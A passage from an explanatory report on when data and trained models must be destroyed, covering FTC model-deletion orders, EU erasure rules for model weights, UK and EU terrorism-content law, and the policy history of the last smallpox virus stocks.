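| Everalbum | 2021 | It misled users of a photo app about face recognition and the deletion of their photos | Face-recognition models trained on users' photos |
| WW International (formerly Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Its weight-loss app collected children's data without parental consent | The data and any models built with them |
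| Rite Aid | 2023 | Its face-recognition system wrongly flagged shoppers as likely thieves | The images and any models derived from them |

The Everalbum order gave the company 90 days to destroy the models and required a statement under penalty of perjury that it had done so, but no technical proof. The FTC thus relied on the threat of punishment for lying. That threat may work well against a company with identifiable managers, but it is little help once a stranger has a copy.

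In Europe, people can ask a company to erase their personal data, with exceptions for purposes such as research and legal claims. Authorities have disagreed about whether this right covers a model's weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data-protection authority argued that large language models do not store personal data, so the right to erasure applies to a system's inputs and outputs but not to the model itself.

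The European Data Protection Board, which represents the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view that December. It considers a model trained on personal data anonymous only if the chance of getting those data out of it is insignificant. If a developer trained the model unlawfully, an authority can order the developer to erase the data or, where proportionate, the whole model.

The Board's anonymity test is easier to apply to a service that its owner can change later than to weights that outsiders have downloaded. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a comment on the Board's anonymisation guidelines, points out that the assessment of released weights depends on evidence gathered before release. It suggests testing against a stronger attacker than the developer expects. Another option is *differential privacy*, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one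 record can affect the model. The guarantee holds whatever the recipient does with the weights, but the method makes the model less precise.

These rules wouldn't help much with the liver-drug compound, because a molecule's structure is not personal data and the company obtained it lawfully.

### Laws against dangerous content

No general law in the United States or the EU appears to require a company to delete a research file solely because its contents are dangerous. The rules on nuclear secrets and exports mainly restrict who may see or receive information. The Biological Weapons Convention requires countries to destroy biological weapons, including agents, toxins and equipment, or divert them to peaceful purposes, but it has no rule on deleting data.

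British law comes closer, because section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to collect or possess, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A court can order a convicted person to forfeit the record. Academic research is a reasonable excuse, and so is having neither knowledge nor reason to believe that a document contains such information. A company that hadn't noticed its logs described a poison would therefore probably have a defence. Once someone noticed, the company would need another reasonable excuse to keep the record, and a drug-safety project may well have one.

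The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content requires online services to remove such material, including instructions for making weapons for terrorist purposes, within an hour of an official order. It applies only to material the service makes available to the public. The service must keep a copy of what it removes for six months in case a court or investigator needs it.

### The last smallpox stocks

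Governments have argued for four decades about whether to destroy all remaining samples of the smallpox virus. Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them to one of two official collections, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Siberia.

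The plan was to record the virus's genome and then destroy both collections. Scientists published complete sequences in the early 1990s, and in 1996 the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, set 30 June 1999 as the date for destruction. Shortly before that deadline, the Assembly allowed the laboratories to keep the virus for research until 2002, and in 2002 it extended the permission without setting a new date.

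Supporters of destroying the smallpox stocks feared an accident or theft. The last person known to have died of smallpox, Janet Parker, was a medical photographer in Birmingham who caught it in 1978 from virus held by a laboratory in her building. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, thought destroying the stocks would also make clear that anyone who kept the virus afterwards was committing a serious crime. Supporters also argued that researchers could do much of their work with the published genome and related viruses.

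Opponents of destroying the two official smallpox stocks wanted live virus for testing new drugs, vaccines and diagnostic tests. They also doubted that these stocks were the only ones, because the Soviet Union had produced smallpox as a weapon and nobody could rule out hidden samples. If another country had kept some, destroying the official stocks would remove the means of preparing a defence without removing the threat.

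Forgotten copies are hard to rule out. Until the summer of 2014, the United States believed that all its smallpox virus was in Atlanta. That July, workers clearing a storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found six vials of it from the 1950s, two of which still contained live virus. American officials later destroyed the vials in front of WHO observers, which let them prove what had happened to those six.

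Advances in synthetic biology changed the argument over whether to destroy the last stocks of smallpox virus. A group of experts advising the WHO concluded in 2015 that laboratories could recreate the virus from its published genome, so the risk of its return could never fall to zero. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered from a supplier. Those who favoured destruction could say that researchers no longer needed to store smallpox virus, because they could make it again in an emergency. Their opponents replied that an attacker could make it too, so the world needed better drugs and vaccines, and live virus to test them on.

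Destroying the two collections would still prevent an escape or theft from either laboratory, but it would no longer make smallpox impossible to obtain. Much of the protection now depends on controlling synthetic DNA. WHO rules bar all other laboratories from holding more than a fifth of the virus's genome as physical DNA, but the complete sequence has been public for more than thirty years. Scientists recorded it partly so that governments could safely destroy the virus. The drug company would make a similar mistake if it archived a full description of its compound before deleting everything else.
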